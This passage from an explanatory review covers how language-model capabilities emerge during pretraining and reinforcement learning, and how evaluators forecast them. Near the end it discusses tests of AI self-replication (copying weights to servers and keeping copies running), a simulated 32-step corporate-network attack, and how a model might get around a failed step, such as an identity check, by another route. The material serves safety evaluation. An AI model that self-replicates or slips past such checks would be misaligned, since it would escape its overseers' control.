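Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested such a dependence by interfering with the training of BERT, a model that learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. In a fully trained BERT model, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In "She builds ugly nests", one head might link "ugly" to "nests" and another "nests" to "builds". The researchers scored this syntactic attention by choosing the best head for each type of relation and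 counting how often it picked out the right word.

They measured grammatical ability separately, with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model succeeds if it scores the correct sentence higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

The loss fell steeply between training steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop, and grammatical ability began to improve rapidly soon after. Both jumps also appeared when measured with continuous scores. The change in attention was therefore a detectable precursor to the grammatical improvement, but it was also abrupt and began only shortly before the improvement did.

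To change the amount of syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss at 100,000 steps | At 300,000 | Grammar score at 100,000 steps | At 300,000 |
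|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training removed the sharp rise in grammatical ability and left the model with a lower score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention is necessary for complex grammar, which is a little too strong, because the suppressed models still did well above chance. Their advantage over guessing was about 70% of the normal model's at 100,000 steps and about half at 300,000. They evidently got many of the sentences right some other way.

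Encouraging the attention helped at first but led to a much higher loss later, with little or no gain in grammar. Suppressing it briefly and then letting it form gave the best results at 100,000 steps. The attention then appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, but the advantage in loss had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues propose competition between two strategies as the explanation. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the loss began to drop sharply around step 6,000, much earlier than usual. These models seemed to rely more on the meaning of distant words and less on nearby grammar. A short period of suppression may give this strategy time to develop without preventing the syntactic one. When suppression lasted well beyond step 6,000, the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred. Ending suppression in the middle of the early drop in loss produced the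 worst models.

A precursor can help a model learn a skill and still be a poor target to maximize. Training favors whichever solution lowers the loss soonest, and that solution can delay or block others. Zucchet and colleagues saw something similar when attention patterns that helped a model guess common employers slowed its learning of where each person worked.

Across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, the amount of syntactic attention did not predict grammatical ability, possibly because all of them had enough. Comparing only finished models would therefore have missed the connection between the two. In the models where Chen and colleagues encouraged syntactic attention, grammar began to improve before the attention had leveled off, which also suggests that a certain amount is sufficient.

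The penalty could have affected something else that grammatical ability depends on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that grammatical ability consistently improved after syntactic attention appeared, even when they shifted its appearance to a different point in training. Penalizing attention between unrelated words by the same amount would be a useful check.

### Measuring how tightly the weights are constrained

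Researchers can also look for periods of change without specifying any feature in advance. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* with the local learning coefficient, which describes how precisely a model's weights must be set to keep its loss low.

Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is *w*². The loss is below 0.0001 when *w* is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is *w*⁴, *w* can be between −0.1 and 0.1. Making the loss limit 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 but the second only by a factor of 10. In general, the volume of weight settings that meet the limit shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where ε is the permitted increase in loss and λ is the local learning coefficient. λ is ½ for *w*² and ¼ for *w*⁴. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

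For a real network, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by making small random changes to a checkpoint's weights, favoring changes that kept the loss low, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Strictly, the coefficient applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a partly trained model hasn't reached, but the estimates were stable throughout training.

"The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning" studied a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. It tracked the local learning coefficient, a measure of the model's complexity, over training. Treating the points where the curve went flat as boundaries divided training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it began to use word positions and learned common longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and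 induction heads in the fourth, when in-context learning improved. Runs with other seeds gave similar divisions.

The theory behind the coefficient predicts sudden switches. With *n* training examples, the best solution is the one that minimizes roughly *n* × loss + λ ln *n*, where λ is the coefficient. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. The first is better up to about 20,000 examples, and the second is better after that. But this describes the best solution for a given amount of data, as in the work of Lavie and colleagues on softmax attention, not the path gradient descent takes. Hoogland and colleagues say the connection between the two is still unclear.

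The stages are wide, and their boundaries don't mark jumps. The researchers smoothed the curve before looking for flat points, and any smooth curve that rises and falls has some. The parts of the induction mechanism formed over two successive stages. Hoogland and colleagues also expect changes to be more gradual in larger models. This fits what Ge and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B, where features for repeated patterns and features sensitive to wider context emerged over much the same long period. Learning in a large model may be better described as overlapping periods than as separate stages.

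The coefficient also can't be used to predict which skill will appear. Researchers could use a change in it to choose checkpoints to examine more closely, but they needed other measurements to identify the induction heads.

### Parts that change while the method stays

Different components may carry out the same mechanism at different checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits, which are small sets of connected components that carry out a task, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they fed the rest of the network misleading information.

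One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In Pythia-160M, some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second group uses this to reduce attention to "John". A third group, called name-mover heads, then copies "Mary" to the output, while other heads make "John" less likely.

Name-mover heads, which copy names, appeared at around 2 to 8 billion tokens, at the same time as the ability to do the task or just before it. One of them formed after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped copying names at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads had taken over. Tigges and colleagues then measured how much each step of the model's method contributed to the answer. The contributions stayed fairly steady, generally above 50%, in models of several sizes.

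Someone who tracked a single attention head could conclude that the mechanism behind the skill had disappeared, when it had only moved. Searching for heads that perform a given function, such as copying the name that occurs once, is more reliable. But the researchers measured the stability of the model's method only after the whole circuit had formed, so their results don't show whether the method's steps developed together or one after another.

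### Earlier, needed and specific

A precursor is a feature that appears before a capability and that the capability depends on. To be a sign of one particular capability, it should also affect that capability more than it affects the model's other behavior.

| Evidence | Appears before the skill | Tested for need | Specific to the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number (He and colleagues) | Yes | No | The information is |
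| Grammatical labels (Liu and colleagues) | Not established | No | Unclear |
| Crosscoder features (Bayazit and colleagues; Ge and colleagues) | In some cases | At saved checkpoints | Varies by feature |
| Syntactic attention (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | During training | Partly |
| Local learning coefficient (Hoogland and colleagues) | Changes alongside it | No | No |
| Name-mover heads (Tigges and colleagues) | At the same time or just before | At saved checkpoints | Probably |

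Only Chen's study comes close on all three counts. Suppressing syntactic attention also raised the overall loss, so it harmed more than grammar. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a collection of general language tasks. Between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, the suppressed models' deficit on GLUE shrank from 5 percentage points to 1, while their deficit in grammar grew from 7 points to 13. The lasting harm therefore seems to have been mainly to grammar, although with three seeds, each grammar score at 300,000 steps is uncertain by about 5 points.

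The crosscoder studies used models that other groups had already trained, so they could test only which features a checkpoint relied on. Holding the early features for word fragments at zero throughout a new training run would show whether the later grammatical features still form and, if so, whether they take longer.

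## Skills added by reinforcement learning

During pretraining, a worked solution of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 separate losses, so the model can improve at some steps while still failing at others. Reinforcement learning on final answers provides much less feedback. The model writes a whole solution, a program compares the answer with the correct one, and the attempt scores 1 or 0.

### Learning from the final answer alone

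Most of the studies below use GRPO or a close variant, in which the model attempts each problem several times, often 16. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and each failure's is −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

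| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 82% |

A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time solves the problem about once in a thousand tries, as in the first row. With twenty steps, it would succeed about once in a million tries, and only one group in 65,000 would contain a success.

Rare success can also make learning look sudden. Suppose a model uses the right method with probability *p* and a wrong one otherwise, and a single adjustable number θ sets *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If training changes θ in proportion to its effect on the success rate, then

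d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)²

The gradient for θ contributes one factor of *p*(1 − *p*), and the effect of θ on *p* contributes the other. Starting from 0.1%, the success rate changes as follows.

| Time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 905 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,013 | 50% |
| 1,026 | 90% |

As in the two-weight model, continuous growth looks like a long plateau followed by a jump on an ordinary plot. While groups average fewer than one success each, GRPO's rescaling speeds up the growth by a constant factor without changing the shape of the curve.

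A long chain of steps therefore resembles a large leap, where a network has to find several variables at once, but partial progress helps only in the chain. Finding three of the four variables in a parity gains nothing, whereas raising the success rate on one step of the ten-step problem from 50% to 100% doubles the chance of solving the whole problem. That benefit is too small to notice while the other steps are unreliable. A leap also depends on the target and the data, but the scarcity of reward depends on what the model can already do. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves the same ten-step problem 90% of the time.

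### Whether the skills were already there

If a model learns only from its own successes, reinforcement learning may just make it do more often what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right, a measure called pass@*k*.

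Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its average score is 5%, but with 128 attempts at each problem it would almost certainly solve all ten. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average has risen to 54%, but it can't solve more than six problems, however many attempts it gets.

Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

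Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. The researchers read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that one original model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also conclude that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the original models, partly because an original model gave high probability to a trained model's solutions. That comparison used only two problems, with 16 solutions to each.

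Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a capability. A model that improves from 5% to 90% success per attempt has gained a capability if the standard is 80% success on one attempt, but not if the standard is one success in 128 attempts, which it already met at 5%. The rare early successes are a precursor that is visible in the score, because reinforcement learning can't start without some success to reward.

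The many-attempts test is most informative on problems that the original model almost never solves. Rewarding the model for solving one problem could still teach it a method that solves another it had always failed.

### Combining skills the model has

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a test from 25 functions that change strings of letters. One function removes adjacent repeats and another doubles every letter, so applying them in that order turns "aab" into "ab" and then "aabb". The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so a model couldn't guess from the names what they did.

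The researchers first taught the functions one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. The model wrote solutions with the definitions in view, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct ones with the definitions removed. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that gave only the functions' names. They tested the model by combining functions that it had not practiced during reinforcement learning.

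Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on pairs of functions stayed below 25%. If the model had known how to combine functions and made independent errors, it would have got about 81% of pairs right, so it evidently lacked a reliable way to combine them. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to around 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model never practiced chains that long.

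More attempts did not close the gap on the longer chains. On chains of five, the model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs led the original by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with roughly a thousand. On single functions and pairs, the gap shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. Before training on pairs, more than half of the model's responses to three-function problems ignored that the functions were combined. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

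The skill of combining functions also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player uses given numbers to reach a target number. Training on string problems raised accuracy on three-number games from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basic arithmetic moves. A model that had not learned those moves failed completely.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a skill well beyond what repeated sampling finds in the original model. But the model already had some ability to combine functions. During training, Yuan and colleagues dropped every problem on which all 16 attempts failed, so the model learned from pairs it could sometimes solve. It had probably also seen many nested functions in ordinary code.

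Other studies also found that models can learn separate skills without reliably being able to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate math skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills too, but training on separate skills did not reliably teach models to combine them.

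Researchers disagree about whether a model needs worked examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of algebra problems, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts after fine-tuning that included two-part chains. Without those examples, it gave no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The paper notes the tension with Yuan's result. The results may differ because Yuan's model practiced on pairs, which it sometimes solved, while the model in *Select and Improve* started with longer chains, where successes would be much rarer.

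Learning the parts first can work better than copying finished combinations. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a Llama model with a billion weights scored 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations when it learned separate skills and then practiced combining them through reinforcement learning, compared with 10.5% when it was fine-tuned only on worked combinations.

### Long failure followed by sudden success

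The many-attempts test suggests that a model can't learn from a family of problems it never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way around this. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions in it during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept exactly the robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colors.

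Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles (128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles), which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. Training it with a reward only for complete solutions did not improve its performance.

The researchers then rewarded partial success, scoring each program by the share of test tapes it sorted correctly. This score rose for about 100 training steps and then leveled off, while the model produced almost no complete solutions. But when they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model could learn. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

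Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but this model was still failing on its training problems, unlike the networks that grokked modular addition. A success rate "below 1%" could also include many successes. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so a rate of just 0.1% would have produced more than 300 complete solutions over the 450 steps. The success rate in the toy equation above grows continuously, yet its curve has the same shape. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale would help show whether the model was improving steadily or found the method all at once.

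The strict score showed no precursor before training, but the partial score improved somewhat before the jump. That progress evidently mattered, since training on complete solutions worked after the warm-up and failed without it. The experiment does not show what changed in the activations or weights during the plateau.

The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles. The partial score rose slightly and then leveled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Partly correct programs may not lead to a complete solution if the features that earn partial credit are of no use in one.

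Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model could combine skills it had learned separately. They trained it to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate practice on features such as gravity and moving boxes. After about 200 steps, its success rate on the training problems jumped to around 70%. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practiced separately, compared with almost none before training, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills combined better here than in *OMEGA* because the pieces of a simulation can go into the same program, whereas combining math skills often requires a new idea.

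### Problems just beyond what the model knows

It is hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds to public models, because nobody knows exactly what they learned in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) addresses this by training new 100-million-weight models entirely on artificial word problems. It measures difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and counts a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer are right.

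During pretraining, the models saw problems with 2 to 10 operations. They could then solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, given 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers used reinforcement learning on four ranges of difficulty and compared the results.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training improved accuracy with one attempt but not with 128, whichever range the models practiced on. This matches Yue's result. But practicing on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised the share of harder problems solved within 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities when the practice problems are at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

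The choice of problems explains much of the apparent conflict between Yue and Yuan. Yue's team mostly tested models on kinds of problem that pretraining had covered well, so reinforcement learning had little to add when models were allowed many attempts. Yuan's team trained the model on short combinations that it could sometimes solve, then tested it on longer ones that it couldn't reliably handle before. This explanation is convincing for these artificial tasks, but in natural mathematics it is much harder to tell which problems lie just outside a model's training.

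The same study tested how much exposure a model needs to an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The models trained on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not extend the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. One percent of the 10 billion training tokens is still roughly 100 million tokens, and the examples covered exactly the basic skills the model would need.

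### Where the intermediate steps come from

The earlier theory showed that written steps and easier examples can break up a large leap. In reinforcement learning, they help in a slightly different way, by raising the success rate until the model gets final-answer rewards often enough to learn from them.

Graded rewards help a model begin to succeed by giving credit for incomplete solutions, as in Sun's puzzles, and they remain useful afterward. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 points. Part of the benefit was that the models less often reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, which rewarding only the final answer would have reinforced.

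Easier problems can substitute for graded rewards, but only if they teach the right skill. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of a model on basic factory puzzles, then trained each on a different family of intermediate puzzles of similar difficulty. The copy that practiced recognizing patterns of colors went on to master the target puzzles, while the copy that practiced reading the colors as binary numbers stayed at a low success rate. The target puzzles also involve recognizing patterns, so the shared method probably made the difference.

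Worked solutions provide feedback on every token, so the model can learn from them without first finding a solution by luck. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. A warm-up on worked combinations raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement therefore came before reinforcement learning began, which would be easy to miss when looking only at the final model.

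Developers often supply worked solutions during midtraining. Zhang and colleagues found that dividing a fixed computing budget between midtraining and reinforcement learning raised scores on the hardest problems by 10.8 points compared with reinforcement learning alone. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) reports a similar benefit for ordinary fine-tuning. In a model with a billion weights, midtraining on mathematics reduced the loss after fine-tuning on math word problems from 0.94 to 0.85, while midtraining on general instructions made no difference.

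Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts they tested. DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave the model examples of methods it might never have produced itself.

### Following skills through reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, instead tracked the order in which solutions to Countdown appeared. They drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. For example, (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) divides the work evenly between two branches, while 3 + (5 × (9 − 2)) puts nearly all of it in the right-hand one. Models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, uneven ones, and still had trouble with trees whose right-hand branch held most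 of the work. Both examples use three operations, so counting steps isn't enough to predict which combination a model will learn first.

In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Because they controlled all the pretraining data and could check each rewrite, they could tell which skills the model already had. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions helped early but then leveled off. The improvement from reinforcement learning came in phases and built on weak basic skills from pretraining.

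*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also reports two phases, in a much larger experiment that applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with a trillion weights, without any human-written solutions. The paper describes an early "discovery" phase, in which the range of problems the model could solve expanded, and a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. If this is typical, a many-attempts test could support either side of the dispute, depending on when researchers ran it.

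The trillion-weight model also learned from fewer attempts than one with 104 billion weights, and reached a higher level. A larger model probably solves more of the problems occasionally before reinforcement learning begins, which would give it more successes to learn from. But Tang and colleagues describe discovery as unlocking dormant pathways, so even the expansion may rely on methods that pretraining had made possible but very unlikely.

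*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 to test how much pretraining contributes. On arithmetic word problems, early checkpoints hardly improved, but rewards for correct answers began to work as pretraining progressed. During midtraining, the model abruptly began to improve a great deal even with random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so those gains must have come from abilities the model already had.

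For that reason, a gain after reinforcement learning is weak evidence of a new skill unless researchers also try random rewards. The timing differed in OLMo-3-7B, where correct rewards again started to work first but the large gains from random rewards came later in midtraining. Between those two points, the model improved with correct rewards but did not yet improve much with random ones.

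## Whether early signs can predict a capability

An evaluator may have to judge whether a model will have a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, before its training ends or even begins. An early sign helps only if the evaluator knows in advance what to measure, has the resources to measure it repeatedly, and sees it change early enough to act. The circles in Nanda's modular-addition network formed early enough, but researchers could identify them only by analyzing the finished network.

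Even when a capability's precursor is known, its presence may be a poor predictor. Suppose an evaluator tracks 100 abilities, 10 of which will appear in the next model. The precursor is already present for 9 of those 10, but also for 27 of the other 90. If the evaluator predicts that all 36 will appear, only a quarter of those predictions will be right. Of the 64 abilities without the precursor, just one appears, perhaps because it developed in another way. Since a capability depends on its precursors, their absence is usually stronger evidence that it won't appear than their presence is that it will.

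Forecasting is easiest for abilities that many models have already acquired. Aoyama and colleagues could use two training settings to predict when induction heads form because they had many runs in which the heads had formed. Emmy Liu and colleagues predicted learning curves for composite tasks from a model's activations, but they needed correct answers to those tasks. Neither method works for an ability that no model has yet shown.

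### Fine-tuning a weaker model first

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) study the harder case, where the starting models all perform at about chance on a task when given a few worked examples in the prompt. They try to predict the pretraining loss at which later models will start to do better.

Researchers can look for early signs of a capability by fine-tuning models on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that get only the prompt, so the ability shows up in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples makes it appear in still weaker ones.

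Snell and colleagues describe performance on a task as a flat line followed by a rising one:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*L* is the pretraining loss, *B* is the score at chance, and *A* is how steeply the score rises once it starts to. *E* is the loss at which the rise begins, and it depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*

They fine-tune many checkpoints on different amounts of data and fit all the constants together. Setting *D* to the number of examples in the prompt then gives the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

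For example, suppose α is 1, and the rise begins at a loss of 2.20 with 3,000 fine-tuning examples and at 1.97 with 300. Each tenfold cut in examples then lowers *E* by 0.23. Going from 300 examples to a prompt with five is a 60-fold cut, which lowers *E* by another 0.41, to 1.56. That extrapolation is nearly twice as long as the measured range of 0.23, so a small error in the curve's shape could change the prediction a lot. The smallest fine-tuning sets in the real experiments also often had a few hundred examples.

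They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models, by fitting the curve to checkpoints with 3 billion weights and checking it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which the rise began. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table compares the training compute of the first model that beat chance with that of the strongest model used in the earliest successful forecast.

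| Task | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

Forecasts from still weaker models missed by more than 0.1. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, which Snell and colleagues attributed to noise. A developer using the method on a new ability couldn't tell in advance which forecasts would fail. The checkpoints used for fitting also came from a single training run, so another run might have given a different result for a skill whose arrival varies with the random seed.

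The researchers also forecast when LLaMA 2 models would become able to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The models with 7 and 13 billion weights solved 0.04% of the problems, and the one with 70 billion solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning these models, the researchers predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest one. They converted this to about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check the forecast because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model that large. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 in the loss would change the predicted size by a factor of nearly three, so a forecast could count as a success in the main experiments and still be far off about the model size at which the ability appears.

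A lead measured in compute is also hard to turn into months. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. A developer with a better training method could reach the predicted loss with little extra compute, and different training text can move the threshold itself. Snell and colleagues found that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, began to do well on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. (Their method correctly predicted which version would improve first.)

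Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have made later, or it may reveal an ability the model already has. The difference matters for safety because if a few hundred examples can bring out a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune the model can already use it. The fine-tuning result would then be evidence of a current risk as well as a future one. The method also needs solved examples of the task, which may be scarce or risky to produce when the task is dangerous. Snell and colleagues expect it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

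Their longest lead is still short compared with how far ahead an ability can be predicted once it is visible. They cite OpenAI, which predicted such abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

### Testing a dangerous ability in parts

Evaluators can also divide a dangerous ability into parts and test each one. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, does this for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests of precursors, which it defines as "skills upstream of hazardous capabilities", and of simplified versions of self-replication.

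As a hypothetical example, an evaluator might divide self-replication into renting a server, copying the model's weights to it, starting the copy and keeping it running. If a model can do everything except rent the server, the evaluator has a warning and knows which skill to watch, which is much more useful than a score of zero on the whole task.

But a model can be able to do each part of a task and still fail at the whole task. With an 80% chance of success on each of the four parts, it would complete all four only 41% of the time, even if combining them took no extra skill. Combining them often does take extra skill. Yuan's model, for example, performed the single string functions well but failed on most pairs until it was trained to combine them. Component tests could therefore prompt a warning too early. They could also give little warning of the final step, because none of them measures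 the ability to combine the parts, and a model might gain that ability in a fairly short period of reinforcement learning.

The effect is larger for longer tasks. *How good is Mythos?* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in at least one of ten attempts. The table shows what would happen if every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attack.

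| Success rate per step | Whole attack in one attempt | At least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |

A modest improvement in how reliably a model completes each step could thus take it from almost certain failure to probable success at least once in ten attempts. Real agents can retry a step or work around it, so the numbers are only illustrative. Counting the steps completed in each attempt would show much of this progress before the model first completed an attack.

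The opposite error is more dangerous: a model might fail one of the component tests and still manage the whole task by a route the evaluators didn't list. For instance, a model that can't rent a server because it fails an identity check might use one that somebody has already given it access to. Minniti's study shows that this is possible in principle, since with some mixtures of data its small networks learned harder tasks before the simple ones those tasks were built on. Failing at a component therefore rules out the whole task only if every way of doing the task needs that component.

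An end-to-end test avoids some of this, because the model chooses its own route. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) uses such a test, in which the model has to make and carry out its own plan for self-replication, including moving its code and weights to another device. The paper contrasts this with earlier work, which mostly tested related skills separately. However, an end-to-end test gives a late warning, because a model that passes it already has the ability under the conditions of the test.

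### Smooth trends and single abilities

Progress looks much more predictable when researchers average over many tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that it is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

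The pace of growth has changed. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, as *METR Time Horizons* recounts, and the first hint of faster growth rested on only six data points. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have predicted a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. The AI Security Institute also reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete is doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

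The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster who estimates the trend correctly could therefore still misjudge when it will cross a particular level.

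The decline in pretraining loss has sped up even more sharply. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

It's unclear how far to extrapolate the new trend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then took effect at once. If so, part of the steep fall comes from a backlog that will run out. On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, according to a comment by nostalgebraist on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The trend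 for the best available model followed whichever company was ahead, so it combined two separate changes.

Even a perfectly steady trend would be little help in predicting when models will gain a particular ability. Suppose that models acquire ten of 100 remaining abilities each month, in an order nobody knows. A forecaster can be confident that 30 will arrive in the next three months, but can give any one of the 100, such as designing a working cyberattack, only a 30% chance of arriving in that time. To do better, the forecaster needs to know something about that ability, such as what its precursors are and whether models already have them.

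Different averages can also show different trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The fourth, based on coding problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a single straight trend. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work.

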